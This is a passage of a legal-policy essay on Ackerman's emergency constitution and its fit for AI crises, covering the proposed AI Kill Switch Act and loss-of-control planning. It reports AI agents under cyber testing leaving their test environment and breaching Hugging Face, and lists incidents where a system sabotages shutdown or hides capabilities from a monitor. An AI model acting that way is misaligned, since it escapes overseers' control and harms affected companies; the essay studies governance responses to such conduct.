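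The authorization of force supports both accounts. The White House first asked for power to deter and pre-empt any future terrorism, and Congress limited it to force against those responsible for September 11. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the administration tried to add words covering the use of force inside the United States, and that he refused. But the text had no expiry date and did not mention detention, and three years later, in *Hamdi*, the Supreme Court read it as permission to detain citizens. Congress was able to refuse some demands in three days, but it left a great deal for others to decide. Under the escalator, a careless first vote would matter less because the approval would expire in two or three months.

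### A vote on what has already happened

The escalator limits how long the government can hold emergency powers, so it does little to restrain a government that can finish what it wants to do in a few days. In Canada, for example, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency on February 14, 2022, over a protest by truckers and others that had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks. Police cleared the streets between February 18 and 20. The House of Commons approved the emergency by 185 to 151 on February 21, seven days after the declaration, and the government ended it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

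The timing of the Commons vote would have satisfied Ackerman's one-week limit, but the protest was already over by then. A no vote could still have required banks to release the about 8 million Canadian dollars they had blocked under the emergency rules. In January 2024, nearly two years after the police operation, a Federal Court judge ruled that the government had been unreasonable to declare the emergency.

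Like the frozen accounts, detention continues from day to day, so a vote can end it, and money can make up for part of the loss. Ackerman wants the constitution to order courts to start hearing habeas corpus petitions as soon as an emergency legally ends. If the first vote failed after seven days, someone arrested on the first day could go to a judge at once and would be owed $3,500 at the rate in his book. A person can still lose a job over a week in jail, but most of the harm grows with the length of detention, which the escalator limits. Because Ackerman focuses on detention, his design looks more complete than it is.

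Other acts are over long before Congress can meet. On the morning of September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney told the military that it could shoot down hijacked airliners. The last of the four planes had crashed a few minutes earlier, but if it had still been flying, the decision would have killed everyone on board. Germany later passed a law authorizing its air force in advance to shoot down a hijacked plane. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, holding that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others.

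Military strikes can also shape the vote that follows. In August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson reported that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, though the second attack almost certainly never happened. American planes bombed North Vietnam on August 5. Congress authorized further force on August 7, by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. By then, members with doubts would have had to oppose an operation that American pilots had already flown.

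Even detention becomes hard to reverse if the government moves the prisoner abroad. On March 15, 2025, the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to fly 137 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. That evening a judge ordered the planes to turn back, but the men spent four months there before a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela. Ackerman's protections for detainees include a prompt appearance before a judge, at which the prosecutor must state the grounds for detention, and regular visits from a lawyer. Both depend on the detainee staying in the country, so his design needs a rule against transfers abroad.

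Ackerman's partial answer to irreversible harm is to forbid some acts from the first hour. Besides being barred from censorship, the emergency authorities could not change the basic laws that organize the legislature, the courts and the executive, and they could never torture. He rejects the law professor Alan Dershowitz's proposal that judges issue torture warrants in extreme cases. He argues that a judge who considered each request carefully would be too slow to stop the ticking bomb that is supposed to justify the warrant, and he expects that in a panic most judges would approve whatever reached them.

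He adds the political reason that officials who have tortured people will lobby to prolong the emergency, and might even support a coup, because they know their victims will demand punishment once it ends. The same reasoning applies to any serious crime committed during the unilateral window, since it could give part of the security services a personal stake in every later renewal vote.

These bans work without a vote, which is a great advantage in the first week. But they cover only acts that would be wrong at any stage. They do not help with acts that could be justified or terrible depending on the facts, such as shooting down a plane or demolishing buildings to stop a fire. For those, Ackerman's design provides an inquest afterwards and, if officials acted in bad faith, a lawsuit.

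### Legislators who cannot meet

The response times above come from legislatures that could still assemble. On September 11 the fourth plane was probably heading for the Capitol or the White House. If it had hit the Capitol during a session, Congress might have been unable to act for months. Governors can fill most Senate vacancies quickly, but the Constitution requires an election for every vacant House seat. Ackerman cites the Continuity of Government Commission, a private study group that in 2003 proposed a constitutional amendment to let Congress fill seats temporarily.

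Congress chose smaller fixes. A 2005 law requires special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are vacant. That year the House also changed its rules so that, after several days of failing to gather a quorum, it can base the quorum on only the members able to attend. The special elections would probably come before the escalator's second vote, due after about two months, but far too late for the first.

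The rule for counting votes also matters more after an attack has killed many legislators. If the 80 percent threshold applied to all House seats, the deaths of 88 representatives would leave the House one vote short, and even a unanimous House could not renew the emergency until elections filled the vacant seats. If only living members counted, a few survivors could approve sweeping powers. With 60 survivors, 31 would make a quorum and 16 could pass the first vote. Counting only living members seems better for the first vote, when speed matters most, provided that replacements arrive before the later votes.

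Germany's joint committee is the most developed alternative. It has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag and 16 from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. No member may belong to the federal government. If an armed attack makes it impossible for parliament to meet in time, the committee can declare a state of defence by a two-thirds vote and then act for both chambers, although it cannot amend the constitution. Parliament can later repeal the committee's laws. If the country is under attack and not even the committee can decide, the state of defence counts as having begun when the attack did.

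That last rule is the opposite of the escalator's, under which an emergency ends unless the legislature votes to extend it. Ackerman's criticism of Poland shows why the lack of a vote is a bad signal when a legislature cannot meet. The Polish constitution allows one 60-day extension, after which an emergency must end whatever the conditions. He calls this gap between law and reality an invitation to lawlessness. An emergency that lapsed because members were dead or trapped would create the same gap, and officials would probably carry on without legal authority. A short automatic extension that ended as soon as a substitute body could meet would avoid this, though a government could exploit it by keeping that body from meeting.

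Physical distance is now less of an obstacle to voting. Most members voted remotely when Spain's Congress of Deputies extended the pandemic state of alarm on March 25, 2020, by 321 votes to none, with 28 abstentions. But an attack on communications could make remote voting impossible too.

### Voting in the dark

Even if members can meet, they may know very little. Ackerman expects even the security services to be "in the dark" at first. A week after September 11, official figures for the dead and missing in New York were above 5,000, nearly twice the eventual death toll. Had a vote been due on September 18, members would have had those figures and no clear account of how the hijackers had prepared.

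Ackerman's opposition-led committees would be least useful at the first vote, because they would have had only days to read documents, most of which contain the same early guesses. Legislators would mostly be deciding whether to trust the executive. This is tolerable for detention, since they can correct a mistaken approval at the next vote. It is much less tolerable if the executive also asks for powers with permanent effects, which a framework could exclude from the first approval.

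### Faster checks

One possible fix is to give irreversible acts a shorter window. American law already does something similar for wiretaps. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it conducts electronic surveillance inside the country to gather intelligence. In an emergency the attorney general can authorize the surveillance at once, but must apply to the court within a fixed time. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop and the government generally cannot use what it collected.

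The rule about use reduces the harm of an act that cannot be undone. An emergency constitution could copy it for searches and seized data, but it would not work for a bombing. The deadline's history is also a warning that short windows can lengthen, just as temporary powers become permanent. The deadline was 24 hours in 1978, Congress extended it to 72 hours in late 2001, and it has been seven days since 2008.

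Most full legislatures also couldn't act within a few hours, so a window that short would require a small standing body. Spain has such bodies, though for another purpose. Each chamber of parliament has a Permanent Deputation of at least 21 members, in proportion to party strength, and when the Congress of Deputies is dissolved, its deputation takes over the chamber's powers over emergencies. In France, the president must consult the Constitutional Council before using Article 16, and the council's opinion is public but not binding. Ackerman thinks an adverse opinion would carry weight with the public, but he doubts the idea would suit the United States, where judges avoid giving advisory opinions.

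A small body can meet within hours, but it will know little more than the executive tells it. On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council voted unanimously that day to condemn the Basque separatist group ETA for the attack, as Spain's government wanted, although Islamist militants had carried it out.

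Secrecy makes this worse. The Bush administration told a few congressional leaders about its warrantless surveillance but did not let them consult their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the program under those restrictions, but he had no power to stop it.

A standing body would therefore need its own experts with security clearance and the power to halt an act, which Rockefeller lacked. It would be safer if it could only refuse permission, not grant new powers, because the worst it could do if the executive misled it would be to fail to object. But a mistaken refusal might block something necessary. Ackerman's rule that the opposition holds the majority on oversight committees would raise that risk, so an even split with a neutral chair might be better for decisions made within hours.

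When a decision leaves no time even for a committee, any restraint has to come from rules settled beforehand. The Harvard literature scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that claims of emergency persuade people to stop thinking, but that the best emergency responses depend on thinking done earlier and practised until it becomes habit. Her examples include CPR and Switzerland's system of nuclear shelters, and she treats the constitutional requirement that Congress declare war as the same kind of procedure. The law professor Stephen Holmes makes a similar point in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), noting that emergency manuals are full of rules written in advance, such as the instruction to put on your own oxygen mask before helping a child.

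Posner and Vermeule, following Schmitt, object that nobody foresees a real crisis, so rules written earlier will not fit it. This is a good argument against a list of permitted measures but a weaker one against procedural rules. Nobody needs to predict an attack to require that two named officials approve any order to use lethal force at home, that someone record the reasons at the time, and that no detainee leave the country before the first vote. Such rules take minutes to follow, and a week later the written record would give legislators a better basis than trust for judging those actions.

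It is uncertain whether officials would follow the emergency constitution's limits before the first vote. Posner and Vermeule think legal limits on the executive are weak or absent in a crisis. Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, replies that legal rules regularly lead presidents to act against their own policy priorities, even without a court order, because enough people in government care about obeying the law. He relies mainly on case studies by Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush. These show that lawyers, inspectors and journalists constrained the presidency in the decade after September 11. This is reasonable evidence about months and years, but much weaker evidence about the first week, when those people have barely begun to find out what the government is doing.

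## Would the design fit an AI crisis?

Ackerman designed the emergency constitution for terrorist attacks. An AI crisis is a fast-moving danger, caused by AI systems or their misuse, that ordinary law cannot contain in time. It could come from a company's own software and last for years.

Nobody seems to have published an application of the escalator to AI. The closest work is *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could turn emergencies into a permanent condition. He suggests that declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, but does not propose that the majority needed for renewal should rise. The analysis here of how the escalator would handle AI is therefore original, and no critics have tested it.

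### Emergency powers over AI in 2026

Rozenshtein imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the American power grid or financial system. He expects the president to respond within hours under IEEPA (the law behind the 2025 tariffs), the Defense Production Act (which lets the government direct private industry), and the president's inherent powers. None of these was designed for AI. IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, so it fits a foreign cyberattack much better than an American company's AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

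The executive also has tools that do not require an emergency. Two members of Congress said the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic AI models, because of their cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their release. Congress does not have to vote for either measure to continue.

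Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would give the secretary of homeland security an explicit emergency power to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The order must be proportionate, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

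The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order. Each year the secretary would update the definitions of the companies and systems the bill covers, so the executive could widen its own power. The power is otherwise narrow. The listed actions concern running a model and giving people access to it, and the bill does not clearly allow an order to stop training a new one.

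| Rule | Who acts | What must have happened | How long it lasts | Who renews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (US, in force) | President | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | One year | President |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK, in force) | Ministers | An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | 30 days, if Parliament approves within seven | Ministers, with simple majorities in both houses |
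| AI Kill Switch Act (US, proposed) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident | No limit | No renewal needed |
| Ackerman's proposal | President or prime minister | An actual attack | One or two weeks before the first vote | Legislature, by rising majorities |

The British act is a general emergency law, and the government did not use it even for COVID-19. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this is an ordinary regulatory power.

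Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the American bill fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". An expiry date would not make the government act faster, but it would limit the damage if the bill were misused.

The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that senators expected no early movement on that bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they did, according to Giella's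 *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

Early plans for an AI system that escapes human control include little about who should hold emergency powers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" now appears in a California law, a Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, without a shared understanding of what it means. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do after a system begins operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four exercises in which players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee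 and recommended a response to an AI crisis. The committee consists of senior executive officials, so these exercises cannot show how Congress would behave.

### Relief, prevention or survival

Ackerman divides emergency powers into relief, which deals with damage already done, and prevention, which tries to stop a second strike, mainly by detaining suspects. He treats threats to the survival of the state separately. An AI crisis could fall into any of these categories, and the rules would differ for each.

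The relief rationale fits an AI failure that disrupts hospitals or air traffic. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, which seems close to this view. Ackerman worries less about relief because nobody regards disaster victims as enemies. The government should act quickly and compensate people later. Shutting down a model is more like seizing a building to stop a fire than jailing a suspect, and the argument that detention grows more wrong the longer it lasts has little force when applied to software.

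If a group used AI to design a pathogen, the police would be looking for people, and Ackerman's design would apply almost unchanged. Prevention could affect far more people than a dragnet, though. In Rozenshtein's scenario, the government monitors all network traffic and screens financial transactions by algorithm. The immediate crisis passes in 48 hours, but the surveillance continues and becomes the starting point for the next emergency. An escalator would be useful here, provided that the legal authority for the surveillance ended with the emergency.

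A threat to the state's survival is the hardest case for Ackerman's theory. His reassurance rationale assumes that the state will survive, but an AI system outside anyone's control might disable the institutions he expects to carry on after an attack. He accepted that a grant of unlimited power "may well be a plausible response" to an existential threat, so his argument gives no clear reason to apply the escalator to the worst AI crisis.

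Officials will not know at the start which kind of crisis they face. A government would also have an incentive to claim that survival was at stake, because that would give it the widest powers. Ackerman wanted constitutions to distinguish between types of emergency and praised Canada's Emergencies Act, which requires a declaration to be renewed every 30 days in a public order emergency and every 120 days in a war. In an AI crisis, this distinction would help only if someone outside the executive could reject the category it chose.

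### Does the harm have to come first?

Ackerman required an actual attack before emergency powers could be used because everyone can see an attack, whereas a president can always cite secret reports of a threat. He could wait for one because the first attack would leave the state standing and the powers were meant to prevent a second. That reasoning fails if the first disaster might be irreparable. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

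But his objection to acting on predictions is even stronger for AI than for terrorism. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could destroy civilization. If such warnings were enough, a president could have declared an AI emergency at any time since.

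A possible compromise, which the Kill Switch bill adopts, is to wait for an incident but not for a catastrophe. The bill's covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include cases in which nobody is hurt, such as when a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its capabilities from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The trigger is still an event that has already happened, as Ackerman wanted.

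Some of those facts could be minor, though. Software often does things its developers did not intend, and an official who wanted to act against a company could probably find an example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a more gradual approach with five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. A legislature could reserve emergency powers for a higher level. It would have to choose the level itself, because Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

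AI incidents can also be harder for the public to judge than an attack, which makes a good trigger because people can see for themselves that it has happened. In November 2026, outages hit email, air travel and banking in the United States. The administration insisted they were not linked, while a former Pentagon official, Brett Goldstein, warned that outages like these could one day turn into a disaster. The public could see the outages but had to rely on officials to say whether they had a common cause, a kind of dependence Ackerman wanted to avoid. An AI trigger would need independent investigators who could check the official account.

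### July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, provides real dates. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills left their test environment and broke into the platform's systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on August 26 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The last column assumes Congress was in session, so Ackerman's one-week limit applied.

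| Date | Event | First vote due if the president had declared an emergency that day |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | The attack begins | July 18 |
| July 13 | The attack ends | July 20 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | July 23 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | July 27 |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes this public | July 28 |

The attack ended well within the period in which Ackerman's design lets a president act alone, and three days before the public heard of it. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until nine days after the attack began, so until then the government could not have known which company to order to stop. Because the problem was detection, a president with unlimited power and no duty to consult anyone would have been just as late. Congress could have voted before most of the facts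 were known without delaying the response.

Ackerman's trigger would not have allowed an emergency declaration. His draft wording requires an attack that kills large numbers of civilians and threatens more attacks on that scale, and nobody died in the breach. The bill that followed might not have covered the breach either. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the bill generally excludes what happens during structured testing, and the breach began in a test. That exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of test it excludes, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents left that environment when they broke into another company's systems. However, the bill applies to systems a company makes available to others, and one of the models was unreleased. The dispute would have gone to court, which is a poor way to settle it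 during a crisis.

Suppose that the law had allowed an emergency and the president had declared one on July 20. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, so OpenAI's report would have been due by August 4. Congress would have held its first vote on the company's conduct eight days before that deadline. The second vote suits the pace of the investigation much better, because it would have been due on September 27, a month after METR and OpenAI published their findings.

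There is also no sign that the president wanted emergency powers. AP reports that Trump encourages "self-policing" and dislikes anything that might hinder an industry he sees as critical to global competition and the stock market. Ackerman's checks are meant to restrain a president who does too much, and they don't help when a president declines to act, because only the executive can declare the emergency.

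### When the danger does not pass

In Ackerman's account, fear and danger fall together after an attack, and the rising threshold reflects this. But a dangerous AI system is just as dangerous eight months into an emergency unless someone has fixed it. Even if the government shuts it down, another company may build an equally capable one. Rozenshtein expects AI to heighten the threat permanently, since the tools that strengthen a government also strengthen its adversaries.

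An effective shutdown also removes the evidence for continuing it. If a model is off and nothing bad happens for six months, some legislators will conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Ackerman wants legislators to treat quiet in a terrorism emergency as a reason to return to normal. That inference would be a mistake if the shutdown caused the quiet, but legislators would have no easy way of knowing that it had.

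The emergency would therefore probably end at the 80 percent stage while the danger remained. The effect would depend on the power involved. When emergency detention ends, the prisoners go home, which is right even though some may be guilty. But if a shutdown order ended, the company could switch its model back on the next morning. A model has no claim to liberty comparable to a prisoner's, and restarting it could harm people who had no vote on it.

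Ordinary legislation is better suited to a danger that lasts, because it can require safety tests, licenses or audits without treating the situation as exceptional. The obvious time to pass it is between the 60 percent and 70 percent votes, when legislators know roughly what happened but still have enough support to keep the restrictions in force while they work. For an emergency declared on July 20, 2026, that period would have run from September 27 to November 27.

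Congress would probably have missed that deadline. The Kill Switch bill, introduced three days after the hypothetical declaration, had not left committee by November 26. A live emergency would have added pressure, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act only 44 days after the September 11 attacks. But that speed is not reassuring, since the law is a good example of the permanent powers Ackerman feared.

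Moving emergency measures into ordinary law normalizes them, as the French law of 2017 showed. This seems more acceptable when the permanent rules govern what companies may do with their systems than when they govern whom the police may search. A law that requires a safety test before a model's release resembles the rules for aircraft or medicines. Emergency surveillance introduced to catch people misusing a model should not become ordinary law in the same way.

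### Twenty-one senators and an industry

Ackerman wanted the blocking minority to protect detainees, who are usually unpopular and have little money. If the government used emergency powers to shut down commercial AI systems, the same minority could protect some of the richest companies in the world.

Even a company that only just qualified under the Kill Switch bill would earn $500 million a year from its system, so a two-month shutdown would cost it over $80 million in revenue. To block an extension, it would need to persuade only 21 senators before a vote scheduled in advance. The eleven least populous states have 22 senators and a little over 3 percent of the country's people. Spending a few million dollars on advertisements in those states would be a sensible investment for the company.

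Such a vote could be close in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes to keep a shutdown in force.

| Share needed | Senate votes | Republican senators needed | House votes | Republican representatives needed |
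|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 0 | 218 | 0 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 4 | 261 | 2 |
| 70 percent | 70 | 14 | 305 | 46 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 24 | 348 | 89 |

The emergency declared on July 20 would have come up for its 80 percent vote on January 27, 2027, a few weeks after this Congress first met. More than half of the Republicans in each house would have had to support the shutdown, possibly against the wishes of a president from their own party.

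Lobbyists could argue for ending the emergency without claiming that the company was innocent. They could say that the emergency had served its purpose, that hospitals and small businesses depended on the system, and that China was catching up. Members who were doing a company a favor could use the same respectable excuse that Ackerman wanted to give wavering legislators.

Some pressure would favor extending an emergency. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Republicans such as Moran, Kennedy and Hawley have sponsored bills to restrict AI. Rival companies might also lobby to prolong an emergency that kept a competitor's model offline. But voters are unlikely to stay engaged through four votes in six months, while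 a company losing money every day will follow each vote.

The industry can already block most ordinary bills with 41 senators. The 60 percent step therefore does not make its task in the Senate any easier, but the 70 and 80 percent steps do, because they reduce the number of senators it needs to 31 and then 21.

### An adapted design

The most useful change would be to separate powers over people from powers over AI systems. Detention and surveillance would stay on Ackerman's schedule of rising supermajorities. Orders to shut down, isolate or limit an AI system would need a smaller final majority, and each order would have to name the system and company concerned.

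| Vote | Powers over people | Powers over named AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Within one week | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Two months later | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Two months later | 70 percent | 60 percent |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 60 percent |

This would reduce the industry's advantage and still give the government a reason to seek support from other parties. It would also bring back the weakness that Ackerman saw in South Africa's rule, since a party with 60 percent of the seats could renew its orders indefinitely. The distinction could become hard to apply, because millions of people may use a system to work, search for information or organize politically, and shutting it down would restrict them as well as the company. Courts would have to examine whether an order was really about safety.

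Emergency powers over AI systems should require an actual incident serious enough to show that a named system had escaped its operators' control, even if nobody had yet died, while powers over people should still require an attack. An independent technical body would confirm the facts within two or three days, while a temporary order was already in force. That body would depend heavily on the company's own records and might make mistakes in the time available. The rule would also offer no protection against a system that gave no warning before it caused a disaster. Allowing forecasts to trigger the powers would bring back the manipulation Ackerman feared, and avoiding that seems to require accepting some risk of missing a sudden catastrophe.

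A shutdown also needs a rule for how it ends. If the legislature declined to renew an order, the system could stay off for another 60 days while the company showed a court or regulator that it had fixed the fault. This would allow some time to respond under ordinary law and make a failed renewal vote less dangerous. But it would also let a government that had lost the vote keep a company's product off the market for two more months, which might ruin a smaller competitor.

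A president's refusal to declare an emergency would be harder to remedy. In a parliamentary system, the legislature can replace the government. In the United States, a law ordering a shutdown would need the president's signature or two-thirds majorities in Congress. Congress could pass a law in advance requiring companies to suspend a system themselves once the technical body had confirmed an incident, and the courts could enforce it. That would prevent the president from protecting a favored company. However, a false alarm could then shut down an important service without a decision by any elected official, so the law would need to allow a quick vote to cancel the suspension.

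Ackerman's opposition-led committees would need access to the AI company's documents as well as the government's. In July, OpenAI was better able than any government agency to work out what its AI agents had done. The committees would also need technical staff, who might still struggle because newer models are becoming harder to explain. Each additional person with access would increase the risk of leaking trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and companies would cite this risk to justify withholding records. The 15-day reporting period should be much shorter. A first report within 72 hours would reach legislators before their first vote, although it would contain many errors.

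Compensation could reduce the lobbying. The government would pay companies that had to suspend similar systems as a precaution, but not the company whose system had caused the incident. This follows Ackerman's treatment of innocent detainees, and it would give the compensated companies less reason to seek an early end to the emergency. But fully compensating five companies for two months would cost more than $400 million even if each had only the bill's minimum revenue, and the largest companies would claim many times more. Officials who had to find the money might hesitate to order necessary suspensions.

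None of these changes deals with a crisis that threatens the state's survival. One possibility is to reverse Ackerman's order and require broad support at the start, before the government gets its widest powers. A proposal defended on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog would do this for "transformative emergency action", requiring agreement across parties and political institutions. Two critics called that requirement "arbitrary and amorphous". A fixed number, such as three quarters of each house, would remove the vagueness but not the arbitrariness. Fear can also produce such a majority very quickly, as it did in the votes after September 11. And if the state's survival really were at risk, a three-quarters rule would let 26 senators withhold the powers needed to meet the threat.

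## Could the design become a route to entrenched power?

If the emergency constitution works, the executive returns to ordinary law. Its worst failure would be to produce entrenched power, meaning power that nobody can lawfully make its holder give up. A president who keeps winning renewal votes does not yet have entrenched power, because legislators can still vote no and voters can still choose someone else, but he does once he controls those votes or can safely ignore them.

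Ackerman warned that open-ended emergency powers could let a would-be dictator "bootstrap his way to permanent power", and much of his design tries to prevent that. An executive could still try to declare a new emergency whenever the old one lapses, use the powers against opponents or to interfere with the election calendar, keep the security apparatus after the emergency ends, or refuse to give up the powers after losing the vote to renew them.

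### Declaring it again

In Trinidad and Tobago, a new proclamation reset the count. Ackerman's rule that the threshold steps down gradually after an emergency would close that loophole, but he does not say in his footnote whether the rule covers a different kind of emergency. He wanted constitutions to treat each kind separately, and he put off deciding whether the escalator should apply in wartime. A president who lost the 70 percent vote on a terrorism emergency might therefore declare a war emergency against the same enemy. Ackerman hoped that a limited state of emergency would give presidents less reason to speak of war, but they would have more reason to do so once the limited powers were about to run out.

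It would be safer to tie the threshold to the events instead of the label. Any new emergency over the same attack, or against the same group, would then start at the last threshold reached. Someone would have to decide whether the events were the same, and this could be the Supreme Court, which Ackerman would already make the final judge of whether an attack counts as an invasion or a rebellion.

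Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack also gives some protection, because politicians cannot invent the damage, though they can still lie about who caused it. On February 27, 1933, a fire gutted the chamber of the German parliament. Hitler's government blamed a Communist conspiracy, and the next day a decree under Article 48 suspended basic rights, which stayed suspended until the regime fell in 1945. Ackerman's draft wording would have ruled out that emergency because the fire killed nobody, but it would not stop a government from blaming the wrong people for a real massacre.

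### Arresting the opposition

Ackerman would forbid censorship and changes to the basic laws, and he would protect political association from the emergency powers. But he does not exempt legislators from detention on suspicion. If the police arrested a senator a week before a renewal vote, she would miss it, even if the government later had to release and compensate her.

If the threshold counts only votes cast, arresting a few opponents could change the result. In Ackerman's example, the Senate votes 75 to 25 and the emergency ends. If seven of the 25 were in detention, the vote would be 75 to 18, or 80.6 percent, and the emergency would continue. If the threshold counts all members, the arrests would not change the result, because the government would still need 80 votes.

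Something similar happened in Germany on March 23, 1933, when the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. All 81 Communist members were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also missing. The government won 82.5 percent of the votes cast, enough to pass even Ackerman's last threshold, but only 68.6 percent of all 647 members, which would have failed at 70 percent. Counting against the full membership would probably not have saved the republic, since storm troopers surrounded the deputies and the government had already rewritten the rules of procedure, but it would have forced the government to break the law openly.

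The simplest protection is to bar the detention of legislators unless their own chamber agrees. Ackerman cites a precedent in the Portuguese constitution, under which a state of emergency cannot affect the rights and immunities of members of the highest state bodies. Journalists and party organizers are harder to protect because almost anyone could claim to be one, so for them his design relies on the safeguards every detainee has and on later penalties. Officials who detained people out of malice could face punitive damages, and prosecutors who misused the powers would lose their law licenses. Like the inquest, most of these penalties come after the emergency ends, so an executive who expects the emergency to last has little reason to fear them.

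### Postponing elections

Ackerman suggests one exception to his protection of political life. He writes that an 80 percent majority could perhaps defer an election once, by six months, though he accepts that people can disagree about this in good faith.

He gives no example, but New York City provides one. A primary election was under way there on September 11, 2001, and the state called it off and held it two weeks later. The danger also appeared in those weeks, when Mayor Rudolph Giuliani, then enormously popular, asked to stay three months past the end of his term to manage the recovery. Two of the three leading candidates to succeed him agreed, but the third refused, the state legislature did not act, and Giuliani left on time.

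An 80 percent rule would let a fifth of one chamber block a request to postpone elections. It would apply from the first day, even though approving the emergency itself takes only a simple majority. India's emergency of 1975 to 1977 suggests what can happen without such a rule. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government jailed opposition leaders and censored the press, and Parliament twice extended its own term by a year through ordinary laws. Gandhi's power never became entrenched, because she called an election in 1977 and lost, but she had been free to choose the date.

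Other constitutions postpone elections automatically. Ackerman notes that in Germany, a parliamentary term that expires during a state of defence is extended until six months after the state of defence ends. Only a vote of both chambers can end it, so members who vote to do so bring forward an election in which they may lose their seats. Poland bans elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards. An emergency there can last at most 150 days, so the longest delay is about eight months. Ackerman's version avoids the German rule's bad incentive because the deferral has a fixed length and legislators cannot repeat it.

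The fixed limit on deferring elections would be hard to keep in a long war. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in March 2024, because its law bans elections under martial law. A single six-month deferral would have required a vote that September, when Russian forces held about a fifth of the country and millions of voters were abroad. Ackerman designed his rule for terrorism, which is less likely to cause this problem.

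In the United States, a framework statute could not carry out the exception properly. Congress sets election day by law and could move it, but the Constitution ends House members' terms on January 3 of every odd-numbered year and a president's term on January 20 after four years. If Congress deferred a November election to May, the country would have no House of Representatives for four months. With no House to approve a renewal, the emergency would lapse, and the president would have a plausible excuse for ignoring a legislature that could not meet. An American version should leave this exception out or limit it to a few weeks.

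### What the emergency leaves behind

When the emergency powers expire, the units that used them remain, and their officers keep their informants, databases and habits of cooperation. Ackerman's ban on torture deals with the most dangerous case, officials who might back a coup to escape punishment. For the other units and officers, he relies on the opposition-led inquest, which can only make recommendations.

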